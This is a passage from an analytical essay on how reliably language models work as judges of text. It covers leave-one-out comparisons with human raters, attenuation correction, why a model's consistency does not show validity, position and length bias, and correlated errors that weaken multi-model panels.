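| Supervisor with another supervisor, model with the average of all three | 0.52 | 0.63 |
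| Both with the average of all three | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Both with the average of the other two supervisors | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The first comparison makes the model look better than a supervisor because the average contains less error than one person's ratings. The second makes the model look worse because each supervisor's own rating is part of the average. The leave-one-out comparison removes the supervisor's rating from the average before comparing either rater with it, so equally accurate raters get equal results. Comparing the model and the supervisor with one other supervisor would also work, but less precisely.

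Recent evaluations still use mismatched comparisons. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge whether proposed formulas met scientific requirements. On 135 sampled items, the judge had a kappa of 0.82 with the majority view of five experts, which they report is within the range of kappas between pairs of experts. But the majority of five is probably more reliable than any one expert, so a judge as accurate as a single expert should agree more with the majority than two experts typically agree with each other. The range is also a lenient standard, because five experts form ten pairs and the judge only needs to match the pair with the lowest kappa.

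*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) compares both AI judges and individual reviewers with the same panel's average ranking of research proposals. One model put 80.5% of pairs in the panel's order, close to the reviewers' 83.1%. But it identified the panel's favourite proposal for only 55% of the research questions, compared with 70% for reviewers. The second result would matter more to a funder choosing one proposal per question. If the average includes each reviewer's own ranks, the comparison favours the reviewers, as in the second row of the table.

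Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) turned leave-one-out comparison into a formal test in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, which requires at least three human raters. The test leaves out each rater in turn and checks, item by item, whether the model or that person is closer to the remaining raters. Because the model is cheaper than a human, it gets an allowance in this comparison. The suggested allowance is 20 percentage points when the humans are experts, and less for crowd workers. The model passes if, with the allowance, it does better than at least half the raters by a statistically significant margin.

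Because of the allowance, a model can pass even if it is closer to the other raters less often than the person it would replace. The test has a more serious weakness when the humans barely agree. If ratings scatter at random around 4, a model that gives every item a 4 will usually be closer to the remaining raters than the excluded rater is. Such a model might well pass against Mohsin's financial experts, whose alpha was about zero. Passing would show that no expert could predict the others' ratings, but it wouldn't make a constant score useful.

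### Do human labels deserve priority?

The largest recent comparison comes from political science. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated text-classification tasks from 14 published studies, such as deciding whether a speech concerns taxes. For each study, 13 language models and the three researchers themselves, all PhD students, used the same written instructions, or codebook, to independently classify 100 texts as belonging to a category or not. The researchers also recruited 165 crowd workers, who each classified 20 texts.

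They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha and divided the studies into two groups of seven by how far the three people agreed.

| | Between humans | Between humans and models, except the weakest model |
|---|---|---|
| Seven studies with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven studies with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The comparison is fair in the sense that it measures both the models and the people against individual people. Crowd workers consistently agreed with the three researchers less than the models did.

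Nakamura and colleagues conclude that recent models are as good as attentive people at applying a codebook, and that human labels should not automatically take precedence when the two disagree. They take the parallel fall in agreement as a sign that the same ambiguous texts are hard for both people and models. But attenuation would produce much of that fall even if every text were equally easy for the models. For two categories, alpha is close to a reliability coefficient, so dividing a model's agreement with the humans by the square root of the humans' agreement with each other gives a rough estimate of the model's correlation with the humans' true scores. The estimates run from 0.60 to 0.82 in the first group and from 0.55 to 0.83 in the second. By this measure, the models were about equally close to the humans' shared view in both groups.

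The models' disagreements with each other are better evidence of shared difficulty because they don't depend on human error. On texts that the three people classified unanimously, the models' disagreement averaged about 0.08 on a scale where 0 means that all 13 agree and 0.5 means an even split. On texts that divided the people, it averaged about 0.25, equivalent to 11 models against two. Some texts therefore seem to be harder for both people and models. Even so, the models mostly agreed on texts that the people classified differently, perhaps because the models share errors.

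The codebook experiment supports the same conclusion. One task asked whether a text discussed an adversary's domestic politics, and Nakamura and colleagues rewrote its instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement between the three human coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Most recent models also agreed more with the human coders, with several reaching between 0.54 and 0.64, while two small models did worse. The same three coders wrote the new rules and reclassified the same texts, so the gain might be smaller for other coders and new texts. Clearer rules may also have narrowed the concept, much as judging an argument's quality by counting its citations would.

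These results partly justify the conclusion. If a model is as close to the true scores as one person is, a disagreement between them is no reason to assume that the model is wrong. The case is weaker when the human label is an average or consensus of several people, because that label contains less error than one person's.

The raters in this study also had no training, pilot coding or discussion, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more. They deliberately avoided discussion because it would have given the raters information that the models lacked. This makes the comparison a fair test of the written codebook, but a researcher deciding whether to replace a trained team needs to know how the models compare with that team. As a partial check, Nakamura and colleagues compared the raters' labels with the original researchers' labels in three studies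 and with specialists' labels in two others. They found no sign that these outsiders disagreed with the raters more than the raters disagreed with one another.

The procedure that Nakamura and colleagues recommend still gives human labels some priority. Under it, researchers exclude any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with each other. That rule makes sense, because the researcher who defines a category usually has a better claim than the model to know what it means. But the rule also relies on human judgement to decide which models to trust.

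For texts that remain ambiguous, they suggest reporting a range instead of forcing a label. If 30 of 100 texts clearly belong to a category and another 20 could reasonably be labeled either way, the share is between 30% and 50%. An employer could do the same with reports that competent managers rate differently, instead of treating the model's score or the managers' average as correct.

### Cases where models fall short of experts

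On some harder judgements, models have agreed with experts less than the experts agreed with each other. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Ten researchers scored proposals that a language model had written, discussed their disagreements in pairs, then revised their scores.

The researchers' initial preferences agreed 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. To get a more reliable standard, Baig and colleagues kept only comparisons in which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. This left 92 pairs. They estimated that other researchers, who had not discussed the proposals with that person, would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable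 5, agreed with them 60% of the time, and no other model did clearly better than chance.

Unreliable labels cannot explain that gap, because the researchers and the models faced the same labels. A rough calculation shows how much error the labels may contain. Suppose that a researcher picks the proposal that most of the pool would prefer with probability a, independently of other researchers and equally often for every pair. Two researchers then agree with probability

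a² + (1 − a)²

An agreement rate of 77% implies that one researcher picks the pool's preference about 87% of the time. A model that always picked the pool's preference would therefore match the labels about 87% of the time. A model that matches them 60% of the time would pick the pool's preference about 64% of the time. Correcting for error in the labels widens the gap between one researcher and this model from 17 percentage points to about 23.

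The automated grader for GDPval, a set of professional tasks that OpenAI published in 2025, came closer to human performance. Experts comparing pairs of deliverables, such as legal briefs or engineering plans, agreed with each other about 71% of the time, and the grader agreed with them about 66% of the time. OpenAI considered the grader less reliable than the experts and did not replace them with it. The table applies the same calculation to both tests, ignoring ties in GDPval.

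| | TASTE | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between experts | 77% | 71% |
| Agreement between the model and experts | 60% | 66% |
| Most that a perfect model could reach | 87% | 82% |
| Estimated rate at which the model picks the pool's preference | 64% | 75% |

Experts agreed less on GDPval than on TASTE's selected pairs, but the model did better on GDPval, so low human agreement alone does not predict how far a model will fall short. TASTE suggests some reasons why models fall short. Switching the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although the rubric told raters not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

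The results have wide margins of error. If the 92 pairs were independent, a model that guessed at random would usually score between 40% and 60%, but the pairs are not fully independent because they reuse 50 proposals. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the model used little computing and could not search the web.

A model that fails to predict researchers' preferences may still have good research judgement. Baig and colleagues note that other studies have measured that judgement by papers' later citations or by the results of experiments. TASTE alone cannot show whether the researchers or the models would have picked the more productive projects.

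### What low human agreement excuses

Low human agreement is a reason not to fault a model for missing a fixed minimum such as 0.70, because that minimum may be close to or above the highest score the ratings allow. A model can still be faulted for doing worse than a person held to the same standard, as happened in TASTE. Low agreement also gives no reason to think that the model would have done well against better ratings.

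Correcting for attenuation raises a correlation but also widens its confidence interval. Suppose a model's scores correlate at 0.40 with one supervisor's ratings of 50 employees, and the supervisor's reliability is 0.52. The corrected correlation is 0.55, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.85, even if the reliability is known exactly, so the model could be much worse than one supervisor or better than the average of two.

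If reliability were only 0.10, near the top of the range for Mohsin's financial experts, an observed correlation of 0.20 from 50 items would become 0.63 after correction. The interval would run from −0.26 to 1.43, well past the maximum possible correlation of 1. An employer with this result has learned almost nothing about the model and needs better human ratings before testing it again. Averaging the ratings of nine supervisors, each with a reliability of 0.52, would raise the ceiling on the observed correlation from 0.72 to 0.95, and a low correlation would then be much harder to blame on the supervisors.

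## Why a model's consistency does not establish validity

Few firms can persuade nine supervisors to rate the same work, but anyone can run a model twice and compare the scores. A correlation of 0.95 between the two runs would not show that the model is a better rater than two supervisors whose ratings correlate at 0.52, though this is a common mistake. The 0.95 measures how closely one rater agrees with itself (intra-rater reliability), while the 0.52 measures how closely different raters agree with each other (inter-rater reliability).

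The comparable human figure is the 0.81 for one supervisor's repeat ratings, but even this comparison favours the model because employees change between appraisals. A fairer test would have managers rate the same written reports again after forgetting their first scores. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) point out in *Rating Roulette* that the collections of human ratings used to test model raters contain no repeat ratings by the same person, so there is usually no human figure to compare with the model's consistency.

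Agreement between two different models is the equivalent of agreement between two supervisors. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models score the same 25 items from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations. The students' average score had a reliability of 0.90, and the models' average had a reliability of 0.63. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the reliability of a single rater was about 0.43 for students and 0.22 for models, so the students agreed with each other more than the models did on this task.

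Loose terminology makes the mistake easier. Hackl, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Is GPT-4 a reliable rater?*, treated repeated runs of one model as different raters and called the result inter-rater reliability. Jiao, Song and Lee (2025), in *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model*, used "intra-rater consistency" to mean Cronbach's alpha across four writing tasks, which is high when the students who do well on one task also do well on the others. A grader who repeated every score exactly could still get a low alpha if some students were good at stories and others at emails.

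### A consistent model and a less consistent manager

Suppose that a model's scores for consultants' reports consist of three unrelated parts:

score = quality + stable bias + noise

Stable bias is an error that the model repeats each time it scores the same report, such as overrating confident prose. Suppose quality accounts for 25% of the variance in the scores, stable bias for 70% and noise for 5%. Two runs share the quality and the bias, so they correlate with each other at 0.25 + 0.70 = 0.95, but each run correlates with quality at only √0.25 = 0.50.

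Suppose the variance in a manager's ratings splits the same way as in the supervisors' ratings earlier, with 52% due to quality, 29% to the manager's own stable views and 19% to noise. The manager's ratings then correlate with quality at √0.52, or 0.72.

| | Model | One manager |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with its own repeat scores | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Correlation with another manager's scores | 0.36 | 0.52 |
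| Correlation with quality | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Random pairs in the right order of quality | 67% | 76% |

The model does better than the managers only in the first row. The second row assumes that the model's errors are unrelated to the managers' (0.50 × 0.72 = 0.36), and the last assumes normal distributions. A firm would notice a problem if it compared the model with its managers, but not if it only repeated the runs.

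The example also assumes that the managers' shared view correlates perfectly with quality. If that correlation is only 0.80, one manager's correlation with quality falls from 0.72 to 0.58. If it is 0.69, the manager and the model are equally accurate, and if it is lower, the model is more accurate. The reliabilities of 0.95, 0.81 and 0.52 would be the same in every case, so we cannot tell from them alone whether to trust the manager or the model.

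A score's correlation with quality cannot exceed the square root of its reliability, so a reliability of 0.95 allows a correlation of up to about 0.97. But high reliability does not guarantee any minimum correlation. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people scored 300 short chatbot responses, and their average score correlated at 0.16 with the number of characters. A program that scored those responses by counting characters would be perfectly consistent but nearly useless as a measure of quality.

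### How consistently models repeat their scores

Models have been assumed to be consistent so far, but their consistency depends on the model, the task and the settings. Much of the early evidence for consistency came from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Over 14 weeks that year, Hackl and colleagues had it rate 108 answers to macroeconomics questions for content and style, from one to five stars. The 12 rounds produced 2,592 ratings, with ICCs between 0.94 and 0.99 for different periods.

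Several features of the design raised those figures. The temperature was set to zero, which reduces variation between runs. The ICCs describe the average of several runs, so a single run would be less reliable. If the 0.94 came from averaging three runs, for example, one run would have a reliability of 0.84. Experts had also written the answers to range in quality from a copy of the model solution to nonsense and strings of symbols. Any rater who can tell an essay from a string of symbols will get a high ICC on such a set. Real students' answers would differ less in quality.

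A second experiment in the same project provides more evidence about validity. Hackl and colleagues rewrote the answers in the style of a rapper while trying to keep the content the same. Style ratings fell and average content ratings stayed level, as they should if the model was judging the two separately. But the separation was imperfect. Content and style ratings correlated at 0.87, and in the one pair of answers the researchers print in full, the content rating fell from four stars to three.

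GPT-4 was less consistent on other judgements. In *Automatically Suggesting Diverse Example Sentences for L2 Japanese Learners* (2025), it rated example sentences for language learners with nearly deterministic settings, and all the ratings were collected on one day. It was highly consistent in judging sentence difficulty, but less so in judging whether a word had the same sense in two sentences or how varied the grammar was. Human raters also agreed poorly on almost everything except difficulty, so both seem to have had trouble with the vaguer criteria.

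*Rating Roulette* provides the strongest evidence against assuming that a model is consistent. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models three times each with identical prompts, leaving random sampling on. In one task, from the SummaC benchmark, the models decided whether a summary was factually consistent with its source article. In another, they chose the better of two MT-Bench conversations or declared a tie. The table gives each model's agreement with itself across the three runs, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

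| | SummaC | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Only one of the six values is above 0.70. Qwen 3, the most consistent of the three models, gave the same verdict in all three runs on 61% of the MT-Bench conversations. The six values are also below the 0.81 for supervisors' repeat ratings, although the coefficients and tasks differ too much for an exact comparison.

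A model with sampling switched off can give exactly the same ratings each time, however inconsistent people's ratings are. People's agreement with themselves is therefore not an upper bound on the consistency one should expect from a model, contrary to what Haldar and Hockenmaier suggest. Their proposal to collect repeat ratings from people is still good, because it would supply the missing comparison.

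### Temperature, prompt and scale

If consistency were evidence of accuracy, lowering a model's temperature should make it more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier tested this on SummaC by switching sampling off, which makes a model give the same answer every time. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on summaries that are consistent with their source and its accuracy on those that are not. Guessing would score 50%.

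| | Agreement with itself, sampling on | Accuracy of one run, sampling on | Accuracy, sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 79.2% |

With sampling switched off, Llama went from erratic to perfectly repeatable, but its accuracy did not improve. Switching sampling off makes a model repeat one answer without making that answer more likely to be right. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that it makes models less accurate, but the losses are no larger than the ordinary variation between single runs, so the evidence of harm is weak. Taking the majority answer from three sampled runs did raise accuracy, by one to three points.

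Li and colleagues found much the same for agreement with people. They compared two models' scores with the average of the 12 students' scores at four temperatures from 0.1 to 1. With ratings on a scale from 0 to 5, the ICC stayed between 0.74 and 0.77 for Llama and between 0.78 and 0.82 for Gemini.

Their study mainly examined the rating scale. Six models scored 5,497 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with fractions allowed, so a model that rated each item consistently could have given proportional scores on all three. After the researchers converted the scores to a common range, the agreement between each model's scores on the three scales averaged about 0.95 for judging toxic language and moral choices. On MT-Bench it averaged 0.74, ranging from 0.48 for Mistral, the smallest model, to 0.87 for Llama. The models ran at a temperature of 1, so some of this disagreement is probably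 sampling noise rather than an effect of the scale.

The scale also affected agreement with people, though less. Across 150 items from all six benchmarks, the ICC between the models' average and the students' average was 0.85 on the 0-to-5 scale and 0.81 on the 0-to-10 scale. Li and colleagues therefore recommend the 0-to-5 scale. On the 25 MT-Bench items, however, agreement was highest on the 0-to-10 scale.

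Repeated runs of the same prompt also don't show the effect of rewording it. In Nakamura and colleagues' codebook experiment, rewording the prompt changed the models' agreement with people. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested a limited set of alternative prompts and found that stronger models' verdicts were more stable.

A model can repeat the same wrong judgment nearly every time it is asked. Yang and colleagues asked models which of two responses better followed an instruction, using 419 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark designed to mislead judges. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, chose correctly 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Taking the majority of five answers gave 48%, because its errors hardly varied. Repeated samples from the same Qwen3 model tended to be right and wrong on the same pairs, with a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97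 even at a temperature of 0.7. On most pairs, such a model is either right nearly every time or wrong nearly every time.

### A test of 21 judges

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the largest study to measure consistency and bias together. In March and April 2026, the researchers tested 21 models from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgements. The models ranged from small, cheap ones to the strongest then available, and all ran at a temperature of zero. The researchers switched off or restricted reasoning in models that could reason before answering, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length.

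They used three benchmarks in which a judge compares two responses. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons with verdicts from human experts, who could declare a tie. JudgeBench supplied 350 pairs, on subjects such as mathematics and coding, in which one response is objectively correct. RewardBench supplied 2,981 pairs in which one response was already marked as better.

Norman and colleagues measured consistency by having 17 of the models judge the same MT-Bench and JudgeBench pairs three to five times and calculating Krippendorff's alpha across the runs. Alpha averaged 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench. These figures are much higher than those in *Rating Roulette*, and one likely reason is that the models ran at a temperature of zero. Norman and colleagues also had the models judge each pair with the responses in the opposite order.

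On MT-Bench, two judges had consistency above 0.95 and position bias above 0.10. Position bias is the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts that favor the response shown first. Qwen 3 8B had the highest consistency (0.992) and the highest position bias (0.192) of all the judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a consistency of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125. Norman and colleagues call this the "consistency–bias paradox". The pattern is expected if the bias is stable, because a judge that always chose the first response would be perfectly consistent.

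The position-bias figures are hard to reconcile with another result in the paper. Norman and colleagues also report that reversing the order of the responses changed Qwen 3 8B's verdict 18.9% of the time on MT-Bench. A judge that must pick one of two responses can favour a position only on the pairs where its verdict changes, so its position bias cannot exceed half of that rate, or about 0.095. The published value is twice as large. Ties might explain some of the difference, or the statistic may be on a different scale from the one described. If the published values are double what the definition implies, neither judge's position bias exceeds 0.10. The main finding still holds, because the rate of changed verdicts supports it without the disputed statistic.

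That rate is most revealing on JudgeBench, where the correct answers do not depend on anyone's taste.

| Judge | Consistency across runs | Verdicts changed by reversing the order | Kappa with the correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.98 | 37% | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.98 | 2% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.97 | 2% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.92 | 22% | 0.58 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.90 | 12% | 0.72 |
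| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.88 | 16% | 0.72 |

The first three judges are almost equally consistent across runs, but two of them are among the most accurate in the study and the other is among the least accurate. MiniMax M2.7 is the least consistent of the six but far more accurate than Qwen 3 8B. A user who chose the most consistent judge would have picked the least accurate one in the table.

Consistency still gave some information about validity. Across all 17 judges, the published consistency and kappa values on JudgeBench correlate at about 0.32, or about 0.60 without Qwen 3 8B. In one caption, Norman and colleagues write that the most reproducible judges are among the least valid, which fits Qwen 3 8B but not Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6. The data show that a consistent judge may be good or bad, not that consistent judges tend to be bad.

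The share of verdicts that change when the order is reversed is a much better guide, with a correlation of about −0.89 with kappa. This is partly arithmetic, because a judge that picks different responses in the two orders must be wrong in one of them. A judge that does this on 37% of pairs therefore cannot average more than about 82% accuracy over both orders. Repeating the same order does not expose errors in this way, because a judge can give the same wrong verdict every time.

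Yang and colleagues also found that the order of the responses affects stronger judges less than weaker ones, but still affects them. On LLMBar, reversing the order changed 32% of Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts and 14.7% of MiniMax-M2.7's.

The two studies differ on bias towards length. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between a response's extra length and a judge's verdict, at most 0.01. Yang and colleagues instead added a fixed string of harmless padding to responses, and their measure of length bias ranged from about 0.13 for MiniMax models to 0.55 for Qwen3-1.7B. The difference may be partly due to the models tested, but it may also be due to the method. In unaltered responses, a bias towards length can be hidden if the longer responses happen to be worse. Padding avoids this problem because it changes the length without changing the useful content.

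A judge's rank also depended on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but came 20th of 21 on JudgeBench. The kappas on MT-Bench all lie between 0.38 and 0.51, so a tiny difference can shift a judge several places, and some of the movement means little. But Llama's kappa fell to 0.28 on JudgeBench, which is a large drop. A model may be fairly good at predicting which response people prefer and poor at spotting which one is wrong, so evidence of the first ability is not enough for someone who needs the second.

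### The gap between raw agreement and kappa

On MT-Bench, the 21 judges matched the human verdict 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap, which averages 39 percentage points, to chance agreement, and warn that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges tell good responses from bad. Their warning is generally right, but chance can explain only part of the gap on MT-Bench.

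From the definition of kappa, the difference between raw agreement and kappa on the same items is

p_o − κ = p_c × (1 − p_o) / (1 − p_c)

Gemini 3.1 Pro had a raw agreement of 0.849. Norman and colleagues put chance agreement at about a third because there are three possible verdicts. With that value, the kappa formula gives 0.77, which is 7.6 points below raw agreement. Even if chance agreement were one half, the gap would be 15 points. The reported kappa is 0.51, which is 34 points below raw agreement.

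The likely explanation is that the two figures cover different items. Norman and colleagues calculate raw agreement only on pairs for which the human named a winner, whereas kappa appears to include pairs the human called a tie. Ties are hard for judges to match. If chance agreement is a third, a kappa of 0.51 corresponds to raw agreement of about 67% on all the pairs. Including the ties would then account for roughly half of the gap, and the correction for chance would account for the rest.

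The low kappas are also weaker evidence about the judges than they seem, because people do not agree much on MT-Bench either. Haldar and Hockenmaier took the 761 conversations that at least two people had judged and found a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48 between people, with an accuracy of 83%. Alpha and kappa are not identical, but by this standard the best judges agree with a person about as well as another person does. Unreliable human verdicts lower every judge's kappa, which may be why 21 very different models had such similar kappas. On JudgeBench, which has objective answers, the kappas range from 0.27 to 0.88.

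### Consistent judges against consistent people

A consistent model may disagree with people because the people's own ratings are unreliable. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) raises the general problem that existing evidence often cannot show whether a judge fails because its scoring is unreliable or because it diverges from human judgement. Tiwari's experiment largely removes this ambiguity, because both the judges and the people were consistent.

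A small version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, generated the 300 responses by answering 100 questions on facts, mathematics, reasoning, writing and following instructions. Nine people scored each response from 0 to 100. Two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored each response three times using a rubric that described what each range of scores meant.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
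|---|---|---|
| Responses given the same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Average distance from the human score, in points | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Average excess over the human score, in points | 23.0 | 9.5 |

The scores of two people correlated at 0.967 on average, and the average of all nine people's scores had a reliability of 0.996. The agreement ceiling is therefore √0.996, or 0.998, so correcting for attenuation barely changes the judges' correlations. Leniency does not explain the disagreement either, because scoring every response higher by the same amount does not change a correlation. The judges ranked the responses differently from the people, in nearly the same way each time. LLaMA was the more consistent of the two judges but was further from the human scores on every measure.

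In the like-for-like comparison between raters, people were also more consistent with each other than the two models were, contrary to the usual impression. Ratings from different people correlated at 0.967, compared with 0.53 for the two models.

The judges did best on factual questions, with correlations of 0.59 for LLaMA and 0.68 for Qwen. On mathematics, LLaMA's correlation was 0.03 and its scores were off by an average of 36 points. Each subject had only 60 responses, so these figures are rough. The mathematics result is still informative because many of the questions presumably have a right answer, which makes errors harder to explain as differences of taste.

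People rarely agree this closely, and the material may explain why they did here. Half of the responses were no longer than 77 characters, and a weak model gives many answers that are plainly wrong. The judges are also far weaker than current models, so the correlations of about 0.3 do not indicate how well a strong model would rate consultants' reports. The experiment shows that a model can repeat its ratings almost perfectly and still judge poorly, even when the human standard is very reliable, but it does not show how often this happens.

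### What consistency does establish

Low consistency rules out high validity, although high consistency does not establish it. Llama 3.1's agreement with itself on MT-Bench was 0.27. If alpha is roughly a reliability, a single run of that model could not correlate with quality, however defined, at more than about 0.51, the square root of 0.27. A user who finds such a value can conclude without human ratings that one run is not enough.

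High consistency establishes that random error is small under the conditions that varied between the ratings. If only the random draw varied, consistency does not measure how much the ratings depend on the wording of the rubric, the rating scale or the order of the reports. In the earlier example, suppose that 20 of the 70 percentage points of variance due to stable bias depend on how the firm words its rubric and the other 50 do not. Two runs with the same rubric still correlate at 0.95, while two runs with differently worded rubrics correlate at 0.25 + 0.50 = 0.75. Quality accounts for 25% of the variance in both cases, but neither correlation is enough to determine that share.

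| What changes between the ratings | Error that can come to light |
|---|---|
| Only the random draw | Sampling noise |
| The order of two reports | Preference for a position |
| The wording of the rubric or the scale | Dependence on the prompt |
| Irrelevant padding in one version | Preference for length |
| The date | Changes to the model |

Providers update the models they host, sometimes without notice. Norman and colleagues warn that their results describe only a five-week period. A firm that tests a model on one afternoon has no evidence that the model will give similar scores to similar reports submitted in March and September.

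Within those limits, consistency has practical value. Two consultants who submit identical reports on the same day should get identical scores, and a firm can reproduce a disputed score when someone appeals. A firm can also expose more kinds of error by varying more conditions. But an error that stays the same under every condition does not affect any of these consistency figures. If the model never checks the market estimate in the appendix, it will overrate that report under every rubric, on every scale and in every run.

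## Whether agreement among several models adds evidence

If one model never checks the market estimate in the appendix, another might. A firm could have five models score each report and average the scores, or accept a verdict only when most models agree. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposed such panels because a single judge has biases that other models' votes might offset.

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if voters are each right more often than wrong, and make their mistakes independently, a larger group is more likely to reach the right majority verdict. Five independent judges who are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions will produce a correct majority 84% of the time. Averaging scores also relies on independent errors. Language models may not make independent errors, since developers train them on much of the same text and by similar methods.

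### Averaging judges whose errors are correlated

Suppose that n judges' errors all have the same variance and that any two judges' errors correlate at r. The variance of the sum of their errors contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, and each covariance is r times the variance. Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides its variance by n², which gives

share of one judge's error variance that remains = (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

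Averaging the scores of five judges leaves 20% of a single judge's error variance if their errors are independent, but 68% if the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.6. As the number of judges grows, the remaining share approaches r, so even an unlimited number of such judges would leave 60%.

In the earlier example of a model that overrates confident prose, quality accounted for 25% of the variance in scores and error for 75%. Suppose the firm adds other models with the same proportions, and all the models share 45 of those 75 percentage points of error. Then r is 45/75, or 0.6.

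| Models in the panel | Error variance left, independent errors | Error variance left, r = 0.6 | Correlation with quality, independent errors | Correlation with quality, r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 33% | 73% | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 20% | 68% | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 10% | 64% | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Unlimited | 0% | 60% | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Any two of the models with shared errors correlate at 0.25 + 0.45 = 0.70, which meets the usual minimum for inter-rater reliability. The Spearman-Brown formula treats everything raters share as true score, so it gives the average of five such models a reliability of 0.92. But that average correlates with quality at only 0.57, compared with 0.72 for one manager's ratings.

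Shared errors also make a unanimous verdict weaker evidence. Suppose five judges are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, a unanimous verdict is almost certainly right. Now suppose all five are wrong on the same tenth of the questions and make independent errors on the rest, so that each is still right 80% of the time. A unanimous verdict is then right only 83% of the time, barely more often than a single judge.

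### How often models make the same mistakes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average. Dividing nine by 1 + (8 × 0.39) gives an effective number of 2.2, so the nine models reduced error about as much as two independent models would.

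The panel's majority was right on 72% of the items. In a simulation with independent votes, it would have been right on about 94%. The best single model matched the panel on these items and beat it on two similar datasets, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. But a user needs correct answers to identify the best model. The nine models were right about 67.5% of the time on average, so using the panel instead of a model picked at random would have gained about 4.5 points.

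Kohli estimates that ten people labelling the same kinds of items would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. The comparison with models favours people because the correct answer is the majority label of 100 people, so mistakes that most models make count as errors but mistakes that most people make do not.

Choosing models from different developers did not remove the correlation. The most strongly correlated pair in Kohli's panel, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) used far more judges but still found an effective number of only about two on three datasets of the same kind.

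*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The difficulty of the questions can't fully explain this, because difficulty alone would leave the answers scattered across the wrong options. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

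Stronger models seem to share more of their remaining errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this across several collections of models, the largest with 349. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared models as judges of pairs of chatbot responses. Errors correlated at 0.21 among five small open models, each run with two different prompts. Among GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were right about 92% of the time, errors correlated at 0.56, and at 0.60 on a second dataset. The r of 0.6 in the example is therefore realistic.

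Wrong answer keys could explain part of the higher figure. If 4% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, and three judges each make independent errors on 4% of the pairs, each judge will appear to be right about 92% of the time. Their apparent errors will correlate at 0.46, because all three disagree with nearly every wrong label. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors hardly changed the correlation among the small open models, but those models were wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so a few bad labels had little effect on it. For very accurate judges, the measured correlation may depend as much on the benchmark as on the judges.

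### Agreement with each other and with people

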